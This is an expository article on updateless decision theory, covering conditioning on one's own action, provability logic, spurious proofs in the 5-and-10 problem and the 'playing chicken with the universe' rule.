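# Conditioning on one's own action in updateless decision theory, and the odd counterfactuals of "playing chicken with the universe"

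## The agent, the universe and the logic they are written in

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice in which an agent picks the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, before taking account of anything it has observed, and treats the choice as the output of its own algorithm. Wei Dai first stated the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Other contributors to the site, and later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to make it mathematically exact.

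Most of the difficulty comes from comparing actions, because the agent has to work out what would follow if its program returned each one, and a fixed program returns only one. An agent that conditions on the other action, or proves things from the assumption that it takes it, can reach bizarre conclusions about what would happen if it took that action. "Playing chicken with the universe" is a rule in an agent's program that makes it take any action it can prove it will not take. The rule is unrelated to the game of Chicken between two drivers. It prevents some bizarre conclusions but allows others. How it does both depends on a few facts about formal arithmetic, which make sense only once the agent and its world are defined precisely.

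### Two programs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, introduced the setting that later work adopted. The universe is a computer program U that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. Somewhere in its code, U calls another program, the agent A, which returns an action. Both programs are deterministic, and A has access to the source code of both. The task is to write A so that U returns as high a number as possible, for many different U that the programmer has not seen. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, pointed out that this is an odd control problem. An engineer normally has an input to vary and a formula for how the result depends on it, but U takes no input and so has only one possible output.

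Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of the agent. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. As a program, with action 1 for taking one box and action 2 for taking both, it comes to this:

```
U():
    big_box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
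    if A() = 1, return big_box
    otherwise, return big_box + 1,000
```

U calls A twice. The call in the first line is the prediction, and the later call is the action. Both calls run the same program, so they always return the same value. U therefore returns 1,000,000 if A returns 1 and 1,000 if A returns 2. This follows from the code of U, regardless of how A works.

Many philosophers would still take both boxes. Causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic philosophy, compares the acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and in that comparison the second box always adds $1,000. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that taking both is also rational when the boxes are transparent, even though those who take one usually leave richer. Writing the problem as a program does not settle that dispute, but it does specify the question for UDT as which output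 of A goes with the highest output of U. The prediction matches the act in every run of U.

A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A causal reasoner who thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and so defects whatever p is. But the two players always act alike, so the outcomes where only one defects never occur, and the real options are 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

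The universe program U can depend on the agent's decision without containing a recognizable copy of the agent's program. Dai's post already considers a universe that never calls the agent's program but calls a different one that always gives the same output. An agent that reasons by deduction can discover such a link without anyone marking where in U its decision matters. This is a large part of the appeal of reasoning from "suppose my program returns 1", and one reason people kept trying to repair that style of reasoning after it ran into trouble.

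### What the theory asks of the agent

In Dai's original version the agent considers each possible output in turn. For each one, a "mathematical intuition" module assigns probabilities to the ways the universe programs might run, and the agent returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai left the workings of the module open. A revision the following year replaced single outputs with policies, a policy being a complete plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes the resulting rule: for each policy π, condition on the statement "The algorithm A always follows π", compute the expected utility, and follow the policy that scores highest. In symbols, the agent chooses π to maximise

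E[ U() | A follows π ].

Conditioning on a statement Y means restricting a probability distribution to the cases where Y is true and rescaling, so that P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y).

The word "updateless" means that the agent evaluates its plan without updating on what it observes. In counterfactual mugging, which Dai's post also writes out as a program, a fair coin lands heads and a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would pay on heads. An agent that has updated on heads sees only a loss in paying. Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just an action and the rule reduces to comparing E[ U() | A()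 = 1 ] with E[ U() | A() = 2 ].

Soares and Fallenstein credit UDT with two ideas, selecting whole policies and using logical counterfactuals. Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would happen if a fixed program returned something other than what it does return. Policy selection is fairly easy to define given these counterfactuals, but they write that no fully satisfactory formalisation of the counterfactuals exists.

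Suppose that A returns 1. The statement "A() = 2" is then mathematically false, like "7 is even", and its falsehood does not depend on chance. A reasoner with a good enough description of the programs gives the statement probability zero, so the formula for probabilities conditional on it becomes 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problem more generally. An agent outside its environment can try things and watch what happens, but an agent that is part of the environment only ever takes one action, and it is unclear what it means for that agent to "choose" a better one.

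Ordinary logic does not help by itself, because it counts "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false. So "if A() = 2 then U() = 0" is true of our agent, and it stays true if 0 is replaced with any other number. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a "counterpossible". Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, one can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), and this would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP. Formal logic does not distinguish sensible counterpossibles from others, since anything follows from a falsehood.

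A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post shows that true advice can lead an agent to a bad choice. In its example, the universe pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent has a source of advice that assigns 99% probability to two statements, that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Both statements are then true, but the first is true only because the agent did not take action 1.

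Slepnev proposed using proof in place of truth. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "A() = a implies U() = u" and returns the action with the largest u it finds. In Newcomb's problem it finds the two implications that follow directly from the code, and returns 1. The agent takes only one action, so the premise "A() = a" is false for every other action, but this does no harm as long as the agent cannot prove it false. If it can, it risks acting on a spurious proof, which establishes the implication only by showing that the agent does not take the action. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on what a formal theory can prove about a program that searches for proofs in that same theory.

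### Peano arithmetic and its blind spots

The theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. These are enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there are infinitely many primes. One can also code programs, their runs and proofs as numbers, so "A() = 1" becomes a very long sentence of arithmetic, and so does "PA proves φ". □φ stands for the sentence "PA proves φ", and ⊥ stands for some fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ is the sentence "PA is inconsistent".

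If A is an ordinary program that halts, PA can prove what it returns by tracing the run, and an agent that searched long enough would find that proof. Slepnev's first agent avoided this by stopping its search at a maximum proof length, which left an arbitrary constant in the definition. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) replaced the limit with a provability oracle, a device that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence, with the idea credited jointly to Nesov. Nobody could build such a device, but Soares and Fallenstein (2015) accept this because the aim is to define what choosing the best action means, and running the definition on a machine is a separate matter.

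The oracle's effect rests on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931: if PA is consistent, PA does not prove its own consistency, the sentence ¬□⊥. For example, a program that checks every possible PA proof in order and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1 will run forever, but PA cannot prove that it will. PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that something is unprovable would also prove consistency. An oracle agent often acts because the oracle has answered "no", and PA may then be unable to prove what the agent does, even though the agent is still deterministic.

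Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. By Gödel's theorem, PA with □⊥ added as an axiom is consistent, but it is unsound because the new axiom is false. Slepnev's 2011 post at first claimed that if the theory proved the agent would not take some action, and the agent then took it, the theory would be inconsistent. After a reader objected, he changed the word to "unsound", since the argument directly shows only that the theory has proved something false. Arguments about these agents generally assume that PA is sound, which few mathematicians would dispute.

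Models explain how PA plus "PA is inconsistent" can be consistent. A model of PA is any structure in which all the axioms hold, and PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in every model. The ordinary numbers are one model. Others, called non-standard models, contain the ordinary numbers and further elements larger than all of them. These extra elements behave like numbers in most respects. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that each is either even or odd, and that each has another non-standard number at roughly half its size. An extra axiom can't exclude them because, as the dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains, this would require a formula that is true of the non-standard numbers and nothing else, and the language of PA has no such formula.

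In some of these models □⊥ is true, because the model contains an element that satisfies the arithmetical definition of "code of a proof of 0 = 1". The axioms don't rule this element out, but it is non-standard, so it doesn't correspond to a proof that anyone could write down, even in principle.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The sentence □φ → φ means that if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true, so PA proves this only for sentences φ that it proves anyway. Taking φ to be ⊥ gives Gödel's second theorem again, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥. The theorem also settles whether a sentence H is true when H is built so that PA proves H ↔ □H. H is equivalent to its own provability, which doesn't make it obvious whether H is true. But PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H, and H is true. The same reasoning applies to agents that search for proofs about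 themselves. If PA proves that a proof of "A() = 2" would lead A to return 2, then PA proves that A() = 2, and by soundness A does return 2, whether or not that is a good idea.

### Checking sentences on a chain of worlds

Working directly in PA is laborious. Provability logic, known as GL after Gödel and Löb, keeps only the parts that matter here: letters that stand for sentences, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box. In *A primer on provability logic*, Fallenstein (2014) recommends GL for UDT because it proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. Unlike PA, GL is also decidable, so a computer can determine whether it proves any given formula.

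The translation of a decision problem uses a letter for each action and each outcome. The agent's formulas refer to the outcomes, and the outcomes depend on the actions, so the definitions are circular. A theorem of de Jongh, Sambin and Bernardi, which van Benthem states in general form, guarantees that such a circular definition can be solved if the letter being defined appears only inside boxes. That is, if a formula φ mentions the letter p only inside boxes, then p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that does not mention p. This solution, called a fixed point, is unique up to logical equivalence and can be found mechanically. A comment under a later post by Slepnev explains that the condition suits agents because an agent has to reason about the universe abstractly, even though the universe may simply run the agent, so the agent's formulas mention actions and outcomes only as things that PA does or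 does not prove.

The mechanical way needs only a table. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each world sees all the worlds with lower numbers. (GL has more general models, with branches, but *Provability logic* explains how to rank their worlds by the longest chain below them, and whether a formula without letters holds at a world depends only on that world's rank.) "And", "or" and "not" work as usual inside each world, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world it sees.

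No world is accessible from world 0, so every boxed sentence holds there, including □⊥. World 0 is accessible from every higher world, and ⊥ is false at world 0, so □⊥ fails at every higher world. World 0 therefore represents a non-standard model in which PA is "inconsistent". Similarly, □□⊥ holds only at worlds 0 and 1.

The finished table shows both whether PA proves a letterless sentence and whether the sentence is true. PA proves it exactly when it holds at every world, and it is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when it holds at all sufficiently high worlds. The second equivalence works because any letterless sentence is equivalent to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. Given that PA is sound, all of these are false of the ordinary numbers, and each is false from some world upwards, so the combination has the same truth value at high worlds as it has for the ordinary numbers.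 Values settle early, because a higher world sees everything a lower one sees and more, so a boxed sentence can change its value only once as the worlds get higher, from true to false. A formula with one box has settled by world 1.

Slepnev (2014), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, has a tiny agent on which to try this. It makes one yes-or-no choice. Let a mean that the agent acts, and o that it gets the outcome it wants. Its rule is to act exactly when PA proves that acting brings the outcome:

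a ↔ □(a → o).

Now suppose the desired outcome o is ¬a, meaning that the agent does not act. Since "if a then not a" is equivalent to "not a", the rule becomes a ↔ □¬a.

| World | Worlds it sees | □¬a | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true, with nothing to check | true |
| 1 | 0 | false, since a holds at 0 | false |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | false, since a holds at 0 | false |

The last column settles on "false", so in reality the agent does not act, and it achieves its goal. The column matches the column for □⊥ in every world, so □⊥ is the fixed point.

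Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies the same procedure to Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. The sentence is false at world 0 and true at every higher world, the same pattern as ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which is true but not provable in PA. The self-affirming sentence H from earlier is true at every world, as Löb's theorem implies.

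In Slepnev's example, PA does not prove that the agent refrains from acting, because the agent acts at world 0. This is the only world on the chain where the agent acts, and it is the one where PA proves a contradiction.

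## What conditioning on an action brings with it

An agent does not need proofs to compare its actions if it has a probability distribution over what its universe might return. It can condition on each action in turn and take the one with the highest expected utility. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

E[ U | A = a ] = Σ u × P(U = u | A = a),

where the sum runs over all possible utilities u. This rule is evidential decision theory (EDT), which Soares and Fallenstein credit to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The updateless rule given earlier, which conditions on "A follows π", is the same rule with policies in place of actions.

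### The case for conditioning

The traditional way to compute expected utility gives each possible state of the world a fixed probability. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, this only works if the states are independent of the acts. For example, passing an exam might add 10 to a student's utility and revising might subtract 1. If she treats "pass" and "fail" as the states and gives passing a probability p, then revising has an expected utility of 10p − 1 and not revising has 10p, so she never revises. Conditioning on the act avoids this mistake without requiring states that are independent of it. If she has a 90% chance of passing given that she revises and a 30% chance given that she doesn't, revising has an expected utility of 8 and not revising has 3.

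Conditioning on an action also takes into account outcomes that the action is evidence for but doesn't cause. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that an evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is strong evidence that the million is in it. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent who matches the agent's action only 90% of the time. With the payoffs given earlier, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting. An agent that searched for proofs of "if I cooperate, I get 2" would find none here, because the statement might be false.

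### Damage that comes with the action

Conditioning on A = a keeps every world in which this program outputs a, along with everything else that is true in those worlds. Some of those other facts may result from the action, but others may be the reason the program took it.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. When the agent conditions on taking the best action, it concludes that cosmic rays have compromised it and that it would then pay a significant sum to have itself reset. It may therefore rank the suboptimal action higher. Soares and Fallenstein call this link a spurious correlation. It reflects what could cause the agent to take the best action, but that cause is irrelevant to what would happen if the agent took it.

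An example with numbers shows how large the effect can be. Let H be the statement that the agent is damaged. H has probability 0.001 and costs 100 whatever the agent does. Action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, so action 1 is better by 5 with or without damage. A damaged agent takes action 1 with probability 0.9. An undamaged agent takes it with probability 0.00001, through a rare slip. By Bayes' theorem,

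P(H | A = 1) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.989,

and so E[ U | A = 1 ] ≈ 10 − 98.9 ≈ −89. Action 2 scores about 4.99, and the agent takes it. The table gives the same calculation for a million agents of this kind.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged agents who take it | 900 | 100 |
| Undamaged agents who take it | 10 | 998,990 |
| Share with damage | 98.9% | 0.01% |
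| Average payoff (conditioning) | −89 | 4.99 |
| Payoff with the risk of damage held at 0.001 | 9.9 | 4.9 |

A theory that uses intervention would compute the last row, because intervention sets the action without changing the probability of anything that came before it.

More experience wouldn't correct the agent's estimate. An undamaged agent takes action 2, gets 5 and learns nothing about action 1. Even if it could read the records of all million agents, it would find that the 910 who took action 1 did average −89. But 900 of those agents were already damaged, so the average is a poor estimate of what an undamaged agent would get from action 1. Only the ten who slipped provide evidence of that.

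The estimate also depends on the agent's own habits. Suppose undamaged agents took action 1 with probability 0.99999 and nothing else changed. Action 1 would then score 9.9, and action 2 would score about −86, because about 91% of the agents who took it would be damaged. Either habit makes the alternative look disastrous, so an agent that starts with the worse habit has no reason to give it up.

Giving an action a small positive probability isn't always enough to correct the agent's estimate of its value. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* considers a simpler problem, in which an agent only chooses between $5 and $10. An agent that is sure it will take the $5 may have a meaninglessly low estimate for the $10, but this situation is very unstable, because the estimates become correct once the agent gives any probability to taking the $10. In the damage example, the undamaged agent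 already has a 0.001% probability of taking action 1, yet its estimate for that action is still wrong by about 99. The probability would have to rise to about 1.7% before action 1 scored higher than action 2. Random exploration could raise it, although *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that acting at random and acting by choice can differ in other ways, such as how predictable the action is.

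One could instead try to ignore every correlation that the action doesn't cause. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT that looks for a feature that matters to the outcome and correlates with the action but is causally independent of it, and then holds that feature fixed. Damage is such a feature. Action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 5 if the agent is undamaged, and they yield −90 and −95 if it is damaged. Action 1 is better in both cases, which is the right answer. But the prediction in Newcomb's problem is also such a feature, and holding it fixed favours taking both boxes. *Egan and Agents* counts this in the test's favour, because it holds that EDT misleads the agent in Newcomb cases. For UDT it is a serious problem, because the theory is meant to take account of predictions.

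Probabilities alone can't distinguish damage from prediction. The same table could describe a predictor, instead of damage, that fines the agent 100 if it expects action 1. The −89 is then a good reason to avoid action 1, and by the standards of UDT the agent should take action 2, since the fine depends on what its program returns. The joint probabilities of action, loss and payoff are the same in both cases but the best action differs, so a rule that uses only those probabilities will get one case wrong. To get both right, the agent also has to know whether the loss depends on the program's output or the output depends on whatever causes the loss.

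### Why ignoring observations does not help

Being updateless does remove some misleading correlations. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, an agent that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay $100 million on reading it, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million.

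After reading the message, an agent that conditions on paying infers that there is no scandal and expects to lose $100 million. If it conditions on refusing, it infers that there is a scandal and expects to lose $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The researcher can foresee this and so sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

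An updateless agent compares the two policies using the probabilities it had before any message arrived. By those probabilities, the scandal has a 0.4% chance whichever policy the agent follows. The policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and the policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million, so the agent refuses. Refusing is correlated with the scandal only once the agent conditions on the message.

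In the damage example, the correlation is there from the start. The agent has nothing to observe, so a policy is just an action, and conditioning on "A follows the policy of taking action 1" still gives −89. An updateless agent sets aside what it has seen, but its prior still includes knowledge of its own program, which is the source of the link between action 1 and damage. It can't simply discard that knowledge, because it also needs it to recognise that a predictor or a copy is running the same program.

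An agent that wants to be updateless but chooses one action at a time, rather than a whole policy, faces a further problem. Having seen o, it wants to condition on "I do a if I see o" without also conditioning on o. Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Conditioning on Conditionals* that this is not an ordinary event that one can condition on. He looks for the distribution Q closest to the prior P in which a is certain given o. He measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can differ depending on whether it is taken from P to Q or from Q to P, so there is more than one candidate for the closest distribution.

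Garrabrant compares the candidates on a case with two observations, o₁ and o₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Each of the four observation-action pairs has probability ¼. The agent wants to suppose that it does a₁ if it sees o₁.

- One approach rules out the combination of o₁ with a₂ and shares its probability equally among the other three. Each then has probability ⅓, and the probability of seeing o₁ falls from ½ to ⅓. This is what happens if the agent conditions on the logical implication "if o₁ then a₁", which is true whenever o₁ is false.
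- The other approach moves the whole quarter to the combination of o₁ with a₁, which then has probability ½. The probability of seeing o₁ stays at ½.

Garrabrant prefers the second, because the choice of an action shouldn't change the probability of the observation that came before it. The difference is much larger when one of the actions is rare. Suppose the agent does a₁ 99% of the time when it sees o₁. Conditioning on the implication "if o₁ then a₂" then rules out nearly all the worlds that contain o₁, and the probability of o₁ drops from 50% to about 1%. If o₁ is bad news, the agent now has a strong reason to plan on a₂, just because it rarely does a₂.

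Garrabrant acknowledges that, in his preferred version, the agent comes to believe it can never affect the probability of its own observations. This seems wrong in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees whether the big box is full, and the predictor decides whether to fill it based on what it expects the agent to do on seeing it. He suggests conditioning for every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head, so that one instance can affect what another sees. But he finds this unsatisfying, because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

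None of this changes the result in the damage example. Garrabrant designed all his candidates to agree with normal conditioning whenever the condition is an actual event. "A = 1" is an actual event, so they all give damage a probability of 0.989.

### Knowing one's own reasons

Defenders of EDT have a reply to examples like this. A background condition such as damage can only influence a deliberate choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that already knows what it believes and wants should therefore learn nothing more about the condition from the choice itself. In the usual phrase, its reasons "screen off" the correlation. If R is a full description of those reasons, then

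P(H | A = a, R) = P(H | R)

for every action a, and the agent can ignore H when it compares actions. Soares and Fallenstein attribute a defence of this kind to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that in most cases an agent with enough self-knowledge will not choose actions for the sake of the news they bring.

Whether the reply works in the damage example depends on where the damage occurs. Suppose first that it corrupts the agent's estimates. Of the damaged agents, 90% greatly overestimate the value of action 1 and take it, while the other 10% reason normally. An agent that inspects its estimates and finds the normal values of 10 and 5 can conclude that it is very probably undamaged, since only about 0.01% of agents with normal estimates are damaged. Those few behave just like undamaged agents, so taking action 1 provides no further evidence of damage. Action 1 scores 9.99 and action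 2 scores 4.99, so the agent takes action 1. The figure of 0.00001 then no longer holds for undamaged agents, because an undamaged agent that reasons this way nearly always takes action 1.

But suppose the damage leaves the agent's reasoning intact and changes its output afterwards, as a cosmic ray might. Damaged and undamaged agents then have the same reasons, so an agent learns nothing about H by examining them. The probability of damage given action 1 is 0.989, as before, and the agent takes action 2. Several philosophers have proposed letting the agent reconsider once it learns what it was about to do, but Soares and Fallenstein judge these attempts largely unsuccessful. Reconsidering can't help if the damage occurs after the agent last reconsiders.

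An evidentialist could answer that the agent should condition on its decision, not on the resulting output. UDT already does something similar, because "A() = 1" is a statement about what a program returns, and a cosmic ray can't change a mathematical fact. This answer works for hardware errors, but one can rebuild the example without any hardware. Suppose A's code contains a long calculation that the agent has not finished, and the agent assigns probability 0.001 to the answer being 7. If the answer is 7, A probably returns 1 and U deducts 100. Otherwise, A almost certainly returns 2. With the same probabilities as before, E[ U | A() = 1 ] is again −89, although the agent can't influence the calculation's answer.

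Evidential Blackmail is also a problem for the screening-off reply, and Soares and Fallenstein present it as a case where Eells's defence fails. Once the agent has read the message, refusing is perfectly correlated with the scandal, however well the agent knows its own reasons. The correlation comes from how the researcher decides when to send the message, and the scandal has no influence on the agent's reasons.

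The screening-off reply can also fail if the agent knows too much about its own reasons. If R is complete and the agent's reasoning is reliable, R settles which action the agent takes. Every other action then has probability zero given R, so the equation above no longer applies to it. The reply therefore needs an agent that knows its reasons well enough to break the link between its action and damage, but not well enough to tell what it will do.

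### Actions of probability zero

E[ U | A = a ] is undefined if the agent is certain that it will not take action a, and an agent can become certain of this by deliberating. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent with too much information about its own beliefs may be able to work out the expected utility of some of its actions and deduce from this that it will not take them.

One objection is that no real agent is in this position. In general the only way to find out what a program returns is to run it, so an agent that is still deliberating should be uncertain about its own action. This objection is reasonable for ordinary computers, but it doesn't cover agents with a provability oracle. Uncertainty also doesn't make the estimates reliable, since the agent in the damage example is uncertain about its action and still goes wrong. Soares and Fallenstein accept that making the agent uncertain about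 what it will do can partly solve the problem, but they find this unsatisfactory.

Filling the gap with a default value is no better. An agent that is certain it will take $5 over $10, and assigns a utility of 0 to any action of probability zero, compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. Its choice confirms its certainty, and it never finds out that the default was wrong.

The chicken rule can also be adapted to probabilities, so that the agent immediately takes any action to which it gives probability zero. This is meant to ensure that every action has a positive probability, because an agent that knew it followed the rule couldn't exclude any action. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may not be enough for an agent with a probability distribution over complete theories of its world, in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues that also covers statements about the agent's own probabilities. There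 the rule may only force an action to have an infinitesimal probability, one above zero but smaller than ½, ⅓, ¼ and every other such fraction.

This happens because the framework lets an agent know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The agent can be certain that the probability of action 1 is below one in a billion, or below any other positive number, but not that it is exactly zero. It therefore can't be certain that the rule applies, and it has no guarantee that it will take the action.

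An infinitesimal probability would make the division possible, but the result could be almost anything. In the damage example, let ε be an infinitesimal, and suppose the agent is damaged with probability ε, while an undamaged agent slips and takes action 1 with probability ε². Nearly all the worlds with action 1 are then worlds with damage, so action 1 scores about −90. If the two probabilities are swapped, action 1 scores about 10. Both events have infinitesimal probability in either case, but the agent's decision depends entirely on which is more likely.

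Benson-Tilsen regards conditioning on events of probability zero as the probabilistic form of the problem of spurious proofs. If an agent is certain not to take an action, probabilities conditional on that action are undefined, whereas a proof that the agent will not take the action implies every claim about what happens if it does.

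## Spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem

An agent that chooses by proof looks for theorems of the form A() = a → U() = u and takes the action with the highest u. The arrow is material implication, so if A() returns 5, every implication that starts with A() = 10 is true. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* illustrates this with the claim that a different choice would have made Santa appear, which is true in a deterministic universe.

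The problem arises if PA proves A ≠ 10, because it then proves all of those implications as well. Soares and Fallenstein show the effect on a program that always returns Low, in a universe where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. A proof search that starts from the best outcome and happens to try Med before High identifies Med as the program's best action, because PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore also proves that returning Med would yield 3.

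Proving an implication is the logical form of conditioning. PA proves A = a → U = u exactly when U = u holds in every model of PA in which A = a, so the agent considers only models where it takes the action, as in conditioning. If PA proves A ≠ a, there are no such models, and PA proves the implication for every value of u. The corresponding conditional probability would be 0/0.

### How the agent proves that it takes the five

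In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program A, and its payoff is the output of a universe program U, which returns 5 if A returns 5 and 10 if A returns 10. The agent should take the $10 bill.

Benson-Tilsen studies an agent with a provability oracle. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that utility. It records the first utility for which the answer is yes and moves on to the next action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Both correct implications follow from the code of U, so the oracle would confirm them, but the agent may record a different utility first and never check them.

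Suppose the agent tries the value 5 first for the five-dollar bill and the value 0 first for the ten-dollar bill. The argument then goes as follows, with an asterisk on each of the two lines that depend on this search order.

1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. PA proves □(A = 5 → U = 5). Line 1 has a proof, and PA can check it.
3. (\*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof and records 5 for the five.
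4. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A = 5). This is trivial, and introduces the supposition that PA proves A = 5.
5. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because a program returns only one value.
6. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a false premise implies anything.
7. (\*) PA proves that if □(A = 5), the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0 and records 0 for the ten.
8. PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, because the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
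9. PA proves A = 5, by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent does take the five.

Lines 2 and 6 establish only that certain proofs exist. PA can prove what the agent records only if it can also prove which proofs the agent would find first. Under the supposition in line 4, A = 10 → U = 20 is just as provable as A = 10 → U = 0, and an agent that tried 20 first would record 20. Benson-Tilsen points out that the marked steps can't always be available. If they were, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

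Line 8 describes what would happen if PA proved that the agent takes the five, and Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that it does, so no line has to assume it. The agent doesn't have to work through the argument itself. The oracle answers yes if a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 exists, and the argument shows that one does.

The chain of worlds gives the same result. At world 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the agent records the first utilities it tries, 5 and 0, and takes the five. At world 1, A ≠ 10 counts as provable because it holds at world 0, so the agent again records 5 and 0 and takes the five. The same happens at every higher world, so A = 5 holds at every world, and PA therefore proves it.

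The agent won't discover a mistake afterwards either. It expected 5 and gets 5, and its belief about taking the 10 is true as a material implication. *Embedded Agency* describes the error as stable because the agent can't correct it by learning or thinking more about the problem.

### Which action the search order selects

Benson-Tilsen works out what such an agent does with any finite number of actions. He assumes that utility depends only on the action taken and that PA proves the correct implication for each action. Let uᵢ be the true utility of action aᵢ, and fᵢ the first utility the agent tries for it.

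The agent always records either fᵢ or uᵢ for aᵢ. If it recorded a third value, PA would prove that aᵢ leads to both that value and uᵢ, and hence that the agent doesn't take aᵢ. But PA would then prove that aᵢ leads to every utility, including fᵢ, and the agent would have found the proof for fᵢ first. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take aᵢ, the agent records fᵢ.

His definitions compare these numbers, with ties going to the higher-numbered action:

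- aₖ is *above* aᵢ if uₖ > uᵢ, and otherwise it is *below* aᵢ.
- aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if uₖ > fᵢ and fₖ > fᵢ.
- aₖ is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem states that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

Part of the proof uses Löb's theorem to show that the agent won't take an action dominated by one below it. Suppose that aᵢ is below aₖ but dominates it. If PA proved A ≠ aₖ, the agent would record fₖ for aₖ and either fᵢ or uᵢ for aᵢ. Both fᵢ and uᵢ are higher than fₖ, so the agent wouldn't take aₖ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if A ≠ aₖ is provable, then A ≠ aₖ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ aₖ, and since PA is sound, the agent doesn't take aₖ. A similar but slightly longer argument rules out any action that fails to dominate one above it.

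The agent always takes some action, so at least one action is safe. Two actions can't both be safe, because the lower one would have to both dominate and not dominate the higher one.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the ten is the higher-numbered action, so the agent takes the five exactly when the five dominates the ten. This happens only if the first utility tried for the ten is lower than both 5, the true value of the five, and the first utility tried for the five. The table applies this test to four search orders.

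| First tried for the five | First tried for the ten | Does the five dominate the ten? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | yes, since 5 > 0 on both counts | five |
| 5 | 20 | no, since 5 < 20 | ten |
| 0 | 3 | no, since the first utility tried for the five is only 0 | ten |
| 100 | 7 | no, since the five is really worth only 5 | ten |

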